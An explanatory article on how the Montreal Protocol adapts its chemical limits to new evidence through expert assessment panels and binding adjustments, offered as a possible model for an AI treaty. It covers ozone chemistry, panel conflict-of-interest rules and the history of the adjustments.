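# How the Montreal Protocol Adapts to New Evidence, and What an AI Treaty Could Borrow

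## The ozone problem and the treaty written to solve it

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* is a treaty under which states limit how much they make and use of certain industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and their relatives. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. Every state has since ratified it, or formally consented to its obligations, and these states and the European Union are its "parties". The first version covered eight chemicals. At eight meetings between 1990 and 2018 the parties changed the limits, the list of chemicals or both, and the list now includes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but have little effect on ozone.

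This history makes the Protocol a leading example of an adaptive regime, which here means a set of obligations that change with the evidence under rules agreed in advance. The negotiators of 1987 specified how often experts would review the evidence and what vote could then change the limits, so members could adjust them without negotiating a new treaty. People drafting treaties on artificial intelligence look to this case because they too would have to set limits, for instance on the computation used to train a model, before anyone knows which limits are right. They want to know whether states will bind themselves early and still correct the limits later.

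### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. At ground level it is a pollutant, but most of it sits in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. Scientists measure it in Dobson units. A typical column of air holds about 300, which would form a layer only about three millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. When the ozone layer thins, more ultraviolet reaches the ground and raises the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

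CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents because they do not burn, have low toxicity and react with almost nothing. Halons, which contain bromine, were used in fire extinguishers. The stability that made these gases useful also keeps them from breaking down in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out. Air currents eventually carry them to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off their chlorine and bromine atoms.

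A freed chlorine atom then runs through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine. Because the chlorine is a catalyst, meaning the reaction doesn't use it up, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Bromine works in a similar way and is about sixty times as destructive per atom.

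The process is much faster over Antarctica. Each winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses the air above the continent, and that air becomes cold enough for clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. According to NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that enable ozone destruction. Reactions on the particles turn the less reactive chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split, so a large amount of active chlorine appears at once when the sun returns in spring. The result is the ozone hole, a region of severe thinning that opens around September each year and closes by about the end of December.

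The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs would harm the ozone layer. They argued from chemistry and laboratory measurements, since nobody had yet seen the damage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* lists a UN plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and a 1985 report by British Antarctic Survey scientists of a hole that returned each spring. A later section examines how settled the science was when governments signed the Protocol in 1987.

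### Why delay is costly

CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of more than 100 years, which means that the atmosphere removes about 1% of the remaining gas each year. At least two thirds of the CFC-12 released in 1987 is still in the air in 2026.

Slow removal has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write B for the amount of a gas in the air, E for yearly emissions and T for the lifetime in years. The yearly change in B is then

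E − B/T

and B stops rising only when emissions fall to B/T. With a lifetime of 100 years, that is 1% of the stock per year. Suppose emissions start at 5% of the stock, which is roughly right for CFC-12 in the mid-1980s. Emissions must then fall by four fifths merely to stop the gas from building up. If governments freeze emissions instead, the stock climbs over the following centuries towards five times its starting size. If they halve emissions, it still climbs towards two and a half times.

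A second lag arises because refrigerators and foam panels hold CFCs for years and leak them slowly, so emissions continue after factories stop production. If a government waits to act until it sees damage, the CFCs already in the air and in products still in use will cause more.

### Vienna first, then Montreal

Governments first adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, on 22 March 1985. It committed its parties to cooperate in research, monitor the ozone layer, exchange data and take "appropriate measures" against harm, but it did not limit any chemical. Negotiators had tried to agree on CFC controls at the same time but failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosol cans, as several of them already did at home, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

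The Vienna Convention set up regular meetings, a secretariat, and a procedure by which the parties could later adopt and amend protocols with specific duties. The conference also asked for talks on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target. The British paper on the ozone hole appeared two months after the Convention. Because the Convention required no cuts, it did nothing for the ozone layer, and the two years before Montreal can be seen as lost. But it may also have shortened the formal negotiations for Montreal, which opened in December 1986 and took only nine months, because governments did not have to begin by arguing about whether ozone was a subject for a treaty.

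The 1987 Protocol limited eight chemicals: five CFCs (CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402). Parties had to hold their consumption of the CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The past level from which a party's cuts are measured, in this case its 1986 level, is called its baseline. For halons, the Protocol required only a freeze, from 1992. The 50% cut in CFCs would take effect by default unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two thirds of the parties' consumption, voted otherwise, so those who wanted a weaker treaty would have had to assemble that majority.

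On the arithmetic above, a halving would only have slowed the rise in CFC-12. The preamble nonetheless named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the "ultimate objective", to be pursued "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge", and the text provided for expert assessments from 1990 and at least every four years after that. The halving never took effect. The current text of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to limit these five CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential.

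### What a party has to count

These limits apply to controlled substances, which the Protocol defines as chemicals listed in one of its annexes, whether pure or in a mixture. The definition excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, so shipping a drum of CFC-12 across a border counts as trade in a controlled substance, but shipping a finished refrigerator that contains CFC-12 does not.

Production is the amount a party makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up entirely in making other chemicals (feedstock). Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70, however much of the chemical was used there that year. This measure is practical because officials need figures only from a limited number of producers and traders, not from millions of refrigerator owners. But it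 does not measure emissions, which are what harm the ozone layer. Producing countries face limits on both production and consumption.

The eight chemicals differ in strength, so the negotiators gave each an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone loss that a tonne of it causes relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 is therefore 1.0 by definition. CFC-115 is 0.6, and halon-1301, with its bromine, is 10. To find its total, a party multiplies each tonnage by the ODP and adds up the results. For 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 the sum is

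(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.6) = 130 ODP-weighted tonnes.

The limit applies to this total, not to each chemical. If the 130 tonnes were a party's baseline, a halving would allow it 65. It could keep all 50 tonnes of CFC-115, which count as 30, and cut CFC-11 to 35 tonnes, or choose another mix depending on which uses were cheapest to replace. CFCs and halons form separate groups with separate limits, so a party cannot offset extra halons with fewer CFCs. The parties can revise the ODPs when the science changes.

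The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit if their yearly consumption of the original eight chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person. These countries are called Article 5 parties, after the article that sets out the arrangement. Financial help for them followed from 1990. Producers elsewhere could exceed their production limits, by 10% of the 1986 level under the freeze, partly so that Article 5 parties could still buy what they needed.

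### Results so far

At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The figure covers controlled uses, so it excludes feedstock, which the Protocol leaves out of its definition of production. It also doesn't measure how much chlorine remains in the atmosphere.

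Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere are falling at a pace limited by atmospheric chemistry. The treaty's scientific panel found, in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), that chlorine in the lower atmosphere from controlled substances fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020, close to what the previous assessment had projected. In the stratosphere over Antarctica, the level of ozone-depleting substances peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

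If current policies stay in place, the 2022 assessment expects total ozone to return to its 1980 values on these dates:

| Region | Expected return to 1980 values |
|---|---|
| Near-global average (60°N to 60°S) | around 2040 |
| Arctic | around 2045 |
| Antarctic | around 2066 |

Only the executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has been published so far. The full report is due at the end of the year, so the dates in the table come from the 2022 assessment, the last one published in full. Those dates may prove optimistic, because a study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), estimates that feedstock leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

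The evidence of recovery is also uneven, and is clearest in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica. Elsewhere, the 2022 assessment reported low confidence that total ozone had begun to rise. The lower stratosphere outside the polar regions showed no recovery, although models predict a small one in the middle latitudes. The size of the Antarctic hole in a single year is weak evidence for or against recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The same weather could have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been at their level in 2000.

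The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimates that the fall in emissions will avoid roughly 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3 to 3.5% a year without controls. The figure is therefore better read as the treaty's benefit over having no treaty than over having a weaker one.

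## How three expert panels feed new evidence into decisions

Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the treaty's expert reviews in three sentences. In order of time, the steps are:

1. At least one year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they will examine.
2. Within a year of starting, the panels send their conclusions to the parties through the Secretariat.
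3. The parties assess the treaty's limits, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to do this from 1990, and at least every four years after that.

Governments make the assessments, using material from the panels. Under Article 2, these assessments are the basis for any decision to tighten a limit or list a new chemical. A government that wants a change can therefore cite a report, and opponents can't easily claim that the issue hasn't been studied.

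Practice now differs from the text of the article. The panels are permanent, and the parties commission each round of reports about three years ahead. For example, a 2019 decision set the topics for the 2022 reports. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, in the year after the reports come out, the heads of the panels write a joint summary and the parties commission the next round. The panels are finishing the 2026 round, and the joint summary will follow in 2027.

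### Who sits on the panels

The Scientific Assessment Panel, to which hundreds of scientists contribute, covers the ozone layer and related atmospheric science, including links between ozone and climate. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone loss on human health and the environment, and most of its members study how light affects living things or chemicals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers the uses of controlled chemicals, their possible replacements and the cost of switching. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began with four panels in 1988, according to its *Assessment Panels*, and the first Meeting of the Parties approved them in 1989. The parties merged the technology and economics panels into TEAP in 1990.

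The parties endorse the co-chairs of the scientific and environmental panels, and the co-chairs recruit the other authors. The scientists control the text. In 1998, for example, 124 scientists reviewed the draft chapters by mail, and 73 participants met for five days to settle the final changes, according to NOAA. Those participants also prepared the executive summary. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, government representatives negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line.

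TEAP's appointments are more formal, because its members are closer to commercial interests. Individual governments nominate candidates, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The panel should have about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from Article 5 parties. It includes the co-chairs of five technical options committees, which do most of the detailed work on these subjects:

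- flexible and rigid foams
- fire suppression
- methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and in traded goods
- medical and chemical uses
- refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps

Each committee's co-chairs choose its other members, about 20 people, in consultation with TEAP and each candidate's government. Serving government delegates can't be members. Members act as individual experts, regardless of who nominated them, and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. They aren't paid a salary for the work.

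### From a committee's report to a decision

Besides the assessments every four years, TEAP reports on technical progress every year, usually in May or June. The Open-ended Working Group, a meeting that any party can attend, discusses the report in June or July. Delegates question the experts, ask for more work and draft decisions. The Meeting of the Parties then adopts, changes or drops those drafts near the end of the year.

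A small decision in 2026 went through all these stages. Canada submitted steam plasma arc, a new way of destroying controlled chemicals, for the parties' list of approved methods, and the medical and chemicals committee evaluated it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that the committee found it similar to methods already on the list but distinct enough to need its own entry. Canada then proposed a decision at the July working group, where the United States asked how well the method worked and Bahrain raised the issue of cost. The group sent the draft forward, and in November the parties approved the method for concentrated sources of CFCs, HCFCs (an intermediate generation of refrigerants) and HFCs.

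Most of the panels' work is like this. It is dull, which is probably part of its value, because delegates learn over many minor decisions whether the experts' advice is reliable before they need it for a major one.

### Why companies send their engineers

Few civil servants or atmospheric chemists can say whether a refrigerator factory can do without CFC-12, by what year and at what price. The people who can answer mostly work for companies that would bear the cost of a ban. Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, examined how the Protocol dealt with this problem in his 2002 article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

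Earlier attempts had gone badly. In 1979, the Rand Corporation and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs, regardless of cost. Rand's estimate was 25% and the committee's was 50%. Both studies drew on industry surveys and interviews, and the committee also had a few members from industry. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contest companies' claims, so they could not show that the figures were too low.

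In late 1988, the organisers of the first technology panel recruited mainly from companies that used the chemicals, and also from trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. They formed a separate working group for each kind of use, such as refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Each group reviewed its products to identify which technologies could replace the chemical in each application. The organisers at first excluded companies that made CFCs, because negotiators remembered how long those firms had obstructed controls. They lifted the exclusion in 1990, after the first assessment.

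Companies took part because they needed help. The 1987 treaty had just required a 50% cut, and countries such as the United States had already made the easiest cut by taking CFCs out of aerosol sprays. A working group brought more expertise to a problem than even the largest firm had, and its members could share what they knew without breaching antitrust law. They also learned where markets were heading, and engineers enjoyed working with the best people from rival firms. According to Parson, the panel often found that users could cut further and faster than anyone had thought, and these judgments usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious.

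This impressive record doesn't isolate the effect of industry participation, because the academy's 1979 committee had industry members too. One large difference in 1988 was that companies expected to lose the chemicals whatever they told the panel, so an engineer gained little by insisting that nothing could replace them. Parson himself makes this point. When participants believed they could still block further controls, the panel failed to attract serious people and produced weak reports. Members who found a substitute also went home and persuaded their industries to adopt it. That is welcome in a treaty body, but it means they were to some extent making their own predictions come true, so the panel's good forecasting record is a poor test of its foresight.

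If this is right, governments set a limit before they had reliable information about substitutes, and the limit gave companies a reason to produce better information and share it.

### Conflicts of interest

Under the same arrangement, people judge products that their employers sell, buy or compete with. An engineer whose company owns a patent on one substitute has a reason to find fault with the others. A company that uses CFCs may want a slower phase-out than one that sells alternatives.

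The first safeguard is the mix of members. Parson describes working groups whose organisers chose people with overlapping knowledge and opposed interests, so that someone in the group could recognise an exaggerated claim and had a motive to challenge it. He also says this fails when members think that a report will make or ruin particular firms, because they then stop sharing the knowledge the group was set up to collect.

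The parties added detailed written rules in 2012, which are set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. Members must declare their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. The declarations cover patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, advice to governments on their Protocol policies, and who pays for the member's participation. They also cover the financial interests of partners and dependants. A member may withhold information on grounds such as commercial confidentiality, but must say so and take no part in discussions or decisions on related topics.

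Under these rules, the panel can exclude a member from a decision, or from the discussion as well, if a current interest would make a reasonable person doubt the member's objectivity. Strong opinions and past interests do not count as conflicts. TEAP can remove one of its members from an area of work against the member's will only if three quarters of the other members agree. For an ordinary committee member, the committee's co-chairs can decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP.

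These rules have an obvious weakness: they rely on colleagues to police one another, and three quarters is a high bar among people who have worked together for years. Disclosing an interest also doesn't remove it. In a statement published by the Ozone Secretariat, one TEAP co-chair, who also co-chairs the methyl bromide committee, declares frequent consulting work for the agencies that carry out the Protocol's projects. Long experience with those projects is a good reason to want someone on the panel, but delegates should know about such ties when they read the panel's advice. In a small technical field, it may be impossible to find people who have the experience without the ties.

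The committees admit no observers and keep drafts private, but anyone may send them information or comment on a finished report, and the co-chairs must reply. Members write by consensus and must reflect minority views. TEAP can attach comments to a committee's report but can't change it, except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015) credits the treaty's success partly to expert advice that reached governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Closed meetings probably help with this, since engineers will say more about a rival's or an employer's product when the press is absent. However, outsiders must largely trust that the members' interests are balanced.

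### From the Ozone Trends Panel to London, 1986–1990

The treaty's first revision shows how much the panels contributed and how much came from elsewhere.

The panel process began outside the treaty. By 1986, satellite data suggested that ozone was declining across the globe, while ground instruments showed a smaller decline. Satellite instruments can degrade in orbit, so the trend might have been an error. In October 1986, NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel with NOAA, the US aviation authority and two UN bodies. More than 100 scientists took part. According to NOAA, their task was to find out whether the decline would still appear after a careful re-evaluation of both sets of data.

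Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, before the Trends Panel had finished its work. An Antarctic research expedition that ended the next month found that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole. In March 1988, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the panel announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%. The decline was small, but it meant that ozone was also thinning over the countries that made and used most of the CFCs, not just over an empty continent with unusual weather.

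The effect on politics and business was quick. Earlier that March, the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had refused a request from three US senators to stop production. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop. In September, before the treaty had come into force, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Lee Thomas, called for going beyond it to a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported his call as a major change of policy.

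This pressure led UNEP to set up the treaty's own panels somewhat hastily late that year. According to Parson, the rush left the panels free to choose their participants and write their reports with little political oversight. The panels reported in 1989. The scientific assessment, available from NOAA, covered polar ozone, model predictions, and the ozone-depleting and warming potentials of individual gases. The scientists concluded that chlorine would keep building up even if every country made the 1987 cuts. To restore Antarctic ozone, countries would have to give up CFCs and halons almost entirely, along with two industrial chemicals that the treaty did not yet cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The technology panel judged that users could do without nearly all of the five listed CFCs by 2000.

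In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs to the list of controlled chemicals. Both the date and the choice of chemicals closely followed the panels' findings. The agreement came 27 months after the Trends Panel's announcement.

In *The role of expertise in governance processes*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann argues that national interests and sovereignty matter as much as claims to knowledge, and objects to treating policy in such cases as a simple result of evidence. The dates partly support him. The US government and the largest producer had both changed position before the treaty's panels wrote anything, so the 1989 reports can't have caused those changes. Thomas's call for a phase-out was also American policy, which other governments had no particular reason to adopt.

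But the Trends Panel was also an assessment by experts, and DuPont's reversal within weeks of its findings is hard to explain by a change in national interests. The 1989 panels then did a narrower job. They gave every government the same account of which chemicals mattered and how soon industry could replace them. Governments still disagreed about cost and fairness, but they had less room to disagree about whether a halving would be enough. The treaty also required them to reopen the question by 1990. Without that deadline, the new findings might have led to the same decisions, but probably later, because someone would first have had to persuade governments to negotiate.

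### The parties choose the questions

TEAP may describe what is feasible, by when and at what cost, but it may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans. The parties do not have to follow its estimates. For 2027–2029, TEAP estimated that helping developing countries comply would cost $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the parties agreed on $695 million.

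Technical advice is not always easy to separate from policy. In 2026 TEAP warned that broad rules against PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, could restrict the supply of substitutes, particularly for firefighting. Delegates had heard the year before that nearly a third of the gases the Protocol controls can count as PFAS, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). TEAP called for regulators in different jurisdictions to align their approaches more closely. When the European Union, which was preparing its own PFAS rules, questioned the panel about this, TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral". A regulator could fairly see the warning as useful technical information or as a body with many industry experts arguing for lighter regulation, and both may be true.

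A more serious limit is that the parties decide what the panels study. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, depletes ozone, but the Protocol doesn't control it. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025), the methyl bromide committee told delegates that it had the expertise to advise on the gas but not the mandate. A year later Lesotho proposed asking TEAP and the scientific panel for an assessment, without seeking controls at that stage. Lesotho withdrew the proposal after briefly presenting it, because African countries needed to consult further. In the discussion that followed, Bahrain and several other countries still objected to taking up the gas, saying that new commitments would overburden them and that farming depended on it. An assessment is the first step towards a limit, which is presumably why governments that feared a limit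 opposed the study.

The panels can also raise a subject uninvited. TEAP's yearly report may include any matter the panel wants to bring to the parties' attention, and every four years the parties ask all three panels to identify significant developments. Any party can also notify the Secretariat of an unlisted substance that it thinks could deplete ozone and that industry is likely to make in quantity. The scientific panel then estimates the substance's ozone-depleting potential, TEAP estimates its likely use and looks for alternatives, and both report to the next Meeting of the Parties. This procedure works best for a new industrial product with few defenders. Many countries don't want to take the next step on a gas as common as nitrous oxide, and better detection would do little to change that.

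### What the parties changed in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties decided in November 2026 to restructure TEAP's medical and chemicals committee and to require reports from its methyl bromide and foams committees only every two years, unless the parties need one sooner. Some technical meetings will take place in person less often. TEAP will present its yearly progress report online, and in 2027 the working group will try meeting for four days instead of five.

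The reasons were workload and money. TEAP and its committees rely on more than 150 volunteers. The Secretariat normally pays travel costs only for experts from Article 5 parties, and the others have trouble getting their governments to pay. The medical and chemicals committee had grown to 40 members in two subgroups, covering subjects as different as asthma inhalers and feedstock chemicals. Delegates had argued for years about whether to split it. TEAP had asked its own committees whether they needed restructuring, and admitted to the United States in July that the committees' answers might be biased.

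Less frequent reports will make the panels slower to report new problems. If a problem appears at a random moment, the average wait for the next scheduled report rises from six months to a year, and the longest wait from one year to two. This delay probably matters little for methyl bromide, because it stays in the air for less than a year, so a late discovery does not leave a stock that lasts for decades. The committee also has less to do, because in 2025, for the first time, no party applied for a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide. But in July 2026 the committee reported that the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had stopped falling, because countries still use it to treat traded goods.

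The foams committee is the more worrying case. Insulating foam holds gases such as CFC-11, which last for about half a century once they escape, so delays in detecting emissions do more harm. At the same July meeting, the EU asked the committee why measured emissions of another foam gas, HCFC-141b, differed from modelled emissions, and the committee could offer only possible explanations. The next scheduled answer to such a question can now be two years away, although any party that notices the problem can still ask for one earlier.

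However, the parties have moved effort from committees whose subjects are shrinking to the medical and chemicals committee, which covers the increasing use of feedstocks. If the restructuring gives feedstocks more dedicated attention, the panel could become better at noticing the problems most likely to arise now, even with fewer reports overall.

The loss from fewer meetings in person is harder to judge. If Parson is right, the panel's reliability came from rival experts questioning one another closely, and from engineers who thought the other members were worth travelling to meet. Video calls may or may not preserve enough of that, and nobody will know for some years. The timing is also awkward, because TEAP expects some members to leave after finishing the 2026 assessment. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) already lists the skills the panel will need when terms expire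 at the end of the year. Many of the experts have served for well over a decade, and their successors will have to learn the work and get to know one another with fewer meetings in person.

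## How limits are changed: adjustments and amendments

The parties have two procedures for turning the panels' findings into obligations. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals the Protocol already lists, and it binds every party without ratification. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for instance by adding a chemical, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

Amendments follow the conventional procedure, since states usually accept new treaty obligations by ratifying them. Adjustments are unconventional because once governments agree on one at the Meeting of the Parties, each state does not decide separately at home whether to accept it. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls this procedure a "more radical move" that avoided some of the main difficulties in changing treaty obligations. DeSombre also describes adjustments as "non-negotiated", which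 is misleading because governments bargain hard over them at the meeting.

### Article 2(9), clause by clause

The rules for adjustments are in Article 2(9) of the treaty, whose current wording appears in the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Clause (a) lists what the parties may adjust on the basis of the panels' assessments:

- the ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs) of listed chemicals
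- the global warming potentials (GWPs) given for CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, which express the warming from a tonne of gas relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide
- the limits on production and consumption, including their size and their dates

Changing a chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) does not always change the permitted tonnage. In 1995 the parties lowered the ODP of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1995). Because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, the new figure reduced each party's baseline and its yearly total in the same proportion, so the permitted tonnage stayed the same. In a group of several chemicals, a new ODP would change how much of one a party could use in place of another.

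Under clause (b), the Secretariat must send any proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Clause (c) requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote "as a last resort". The proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others.

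Clause (d) makes the adjustment binding on all parties. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its "depositary", notifies them. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date.

An adjustment binds "all parties" except those that have not ratified the amendment that listed the chemical, though the clause does not spell out this exception. Those states have no limit on the chemical to adjust. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that 22 of the 198 parties had not yet ratified the 2016 amendment on HFCs. If the parties tightened the HFC limits now, those 22 would be unaffected.

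### How long an adjustment takes

The two six-month periods add up to a year, the minimum under the default rules. Adjustments take somewhat longer in practice because the UN needs time to send out its notice. The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The parties adopted another adjustment on 9 November 2018. The United Nations' notice, *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), went out on 21 December, and the change took effect on 21 June 2019. The 1995 and 1997 rounds also took between seven and nine months from adoption. Including the six months' notice required before adoption, a government can expect to wait thirteen to fifteen months for a proposal to become binding.

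The wait can be much longer if a government learns of a problem just after the deadline for proposals. The parties meet only once a year, so the government has to wait for the next deadline. This can add as much as a year, bringing the total to more than two years. The parties can shorten the wait by calling an extraordinary meeting or by choosing an earlier date for the change to take effect. In 1995 they instead chose a later date for the methyl bromide changes, which took effect in January 1997, five months after the rest of that package.

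A year or two is short compared with the century that a gas can stay in the air. Companies can also start to respond as soon as governments agree on a date, before the change has legal force. Even so, the procedure is quick only compared with other treaties. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings in March 1988, and the tighter CFC limits that followed became law three years later.

### The voting rule

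The 1987 treaty originally required an adjustment to have the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaces the consumption requirement with the two separate majorities. The parties needed an amendment to make this change because the voting rule is part of the treaty's text.

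Weighting votes by consumption gave the largest users of CFCs a strong position, which helped bring them into the treaty but left developing countries with little say. It would also have caused a problem as the treaty succeeded. If developed countries consumed 90 of every 100 tonnes at first, they would dominate any vote. Once they had cut their consumption to zero, developing countries, which had the latest deadlines, would hold all the voting weight. The rule adopted in London avoids this problem, whether or not the negotiators had it in mind.

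Requiring a majority of each group prevents either from imposing limits on the other. About three quarters of the parties are Article 5 parties, so voting together they could reach two thirds without any developed countries, but they also need a majority of the developed countries. Developed countries likewise need a majority of the Article 5 parties.

The parties appear never to have put an adjustment to a vote. They agreed by consensus even on the large changes of 2007. When they deadlocked in November 2003 over exemptions for methyl bromide, they called an extraordinary meeting for the following March and reached agreement there, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Those exemptions were not adjustments, but the episode suggests that the parties are reluctant to outvote one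 another.

The rule may still affect the bargaining. A lone government that opposes an adjustment knows the others could outvote it, so it has a reason to drop its objection in exchange for a concession before a vote. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records which votes governments expected to lose.

### From halving CFCs to banning them

The five original CFCs show how far adjustments can move a limit. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut due in developed countries in mid-1998 with a phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the phase-out forward to January 1996 and added a 75% cut from January 1994. The parties could make these changes by adjustment because the five chemicals were already on the list.

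Under the 1987 schedule, a developed country that consumed 100 tonnes in 1986 could consume 80 tonnes a year from 1994 until mid-1998 and then 50 a year through 1999, or 435 tonnes in total. Under the Copenhagen schedule, it could consume 25 tonnes a year in 1994 and 1995 and then nothing through 1999, or 50 tonnes in total, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential.

When the parties moved the treaty's accounting year from July to January, they kept each party's yearly consumption limit at 100% of its 1986 level. The transition period lasted eighteen months, from July 1991 to December 1992, so the current text gives the limit for that period as 150%.

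An adjustment binds all parties but can set different requirements for them. Developing countries (Article 5 parties) were allowed a ten-year delay, and the parties had to decide which limits it applied to. In 1995 they chose the London schedule, which made the deadline for developing countries 2010. Under the Copenhagen schedule, it would have been 2006.

Despite the Copenhagen ban, companies in the developed world could also keep making CFCs for Article 5 parties' "basic domestic needs", up to their average production for that purpose in 1995–1997. The current text cuts this allowance to 80% from 2003, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 and zero from 2010.

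### The adjustments so far

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs to zero by 2000; tighter limits on halons |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to zero by 1996 and halons by 1994; earlier end dates for chemicals added in London |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide to zero by 2010 in developed countries; HCFCs frozen from 2016 and at zero by 2040 in Article 5 parties |
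| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to zero by 2005 in developed countries and by 2015 in Article 5 parties |
| Beijing, 1999 | Falling caps on what developed countries may produce for Article 5 parties |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses of HCFCs |

The phase-out dates in the table are for developed countries, except where it gives a separate date for Article 5 parties. They do not account for exemptions that the parties can grant.

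The parties tightened the limits on methyl bromide almost as quickly as those on CFCs. In 1995 they gave developed countries until 2010 to stop using it, and two years later they moved the deadline to 2005. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) also added interim cuts of 25% from 1999, 50% from 2001 and 70% from 2003.

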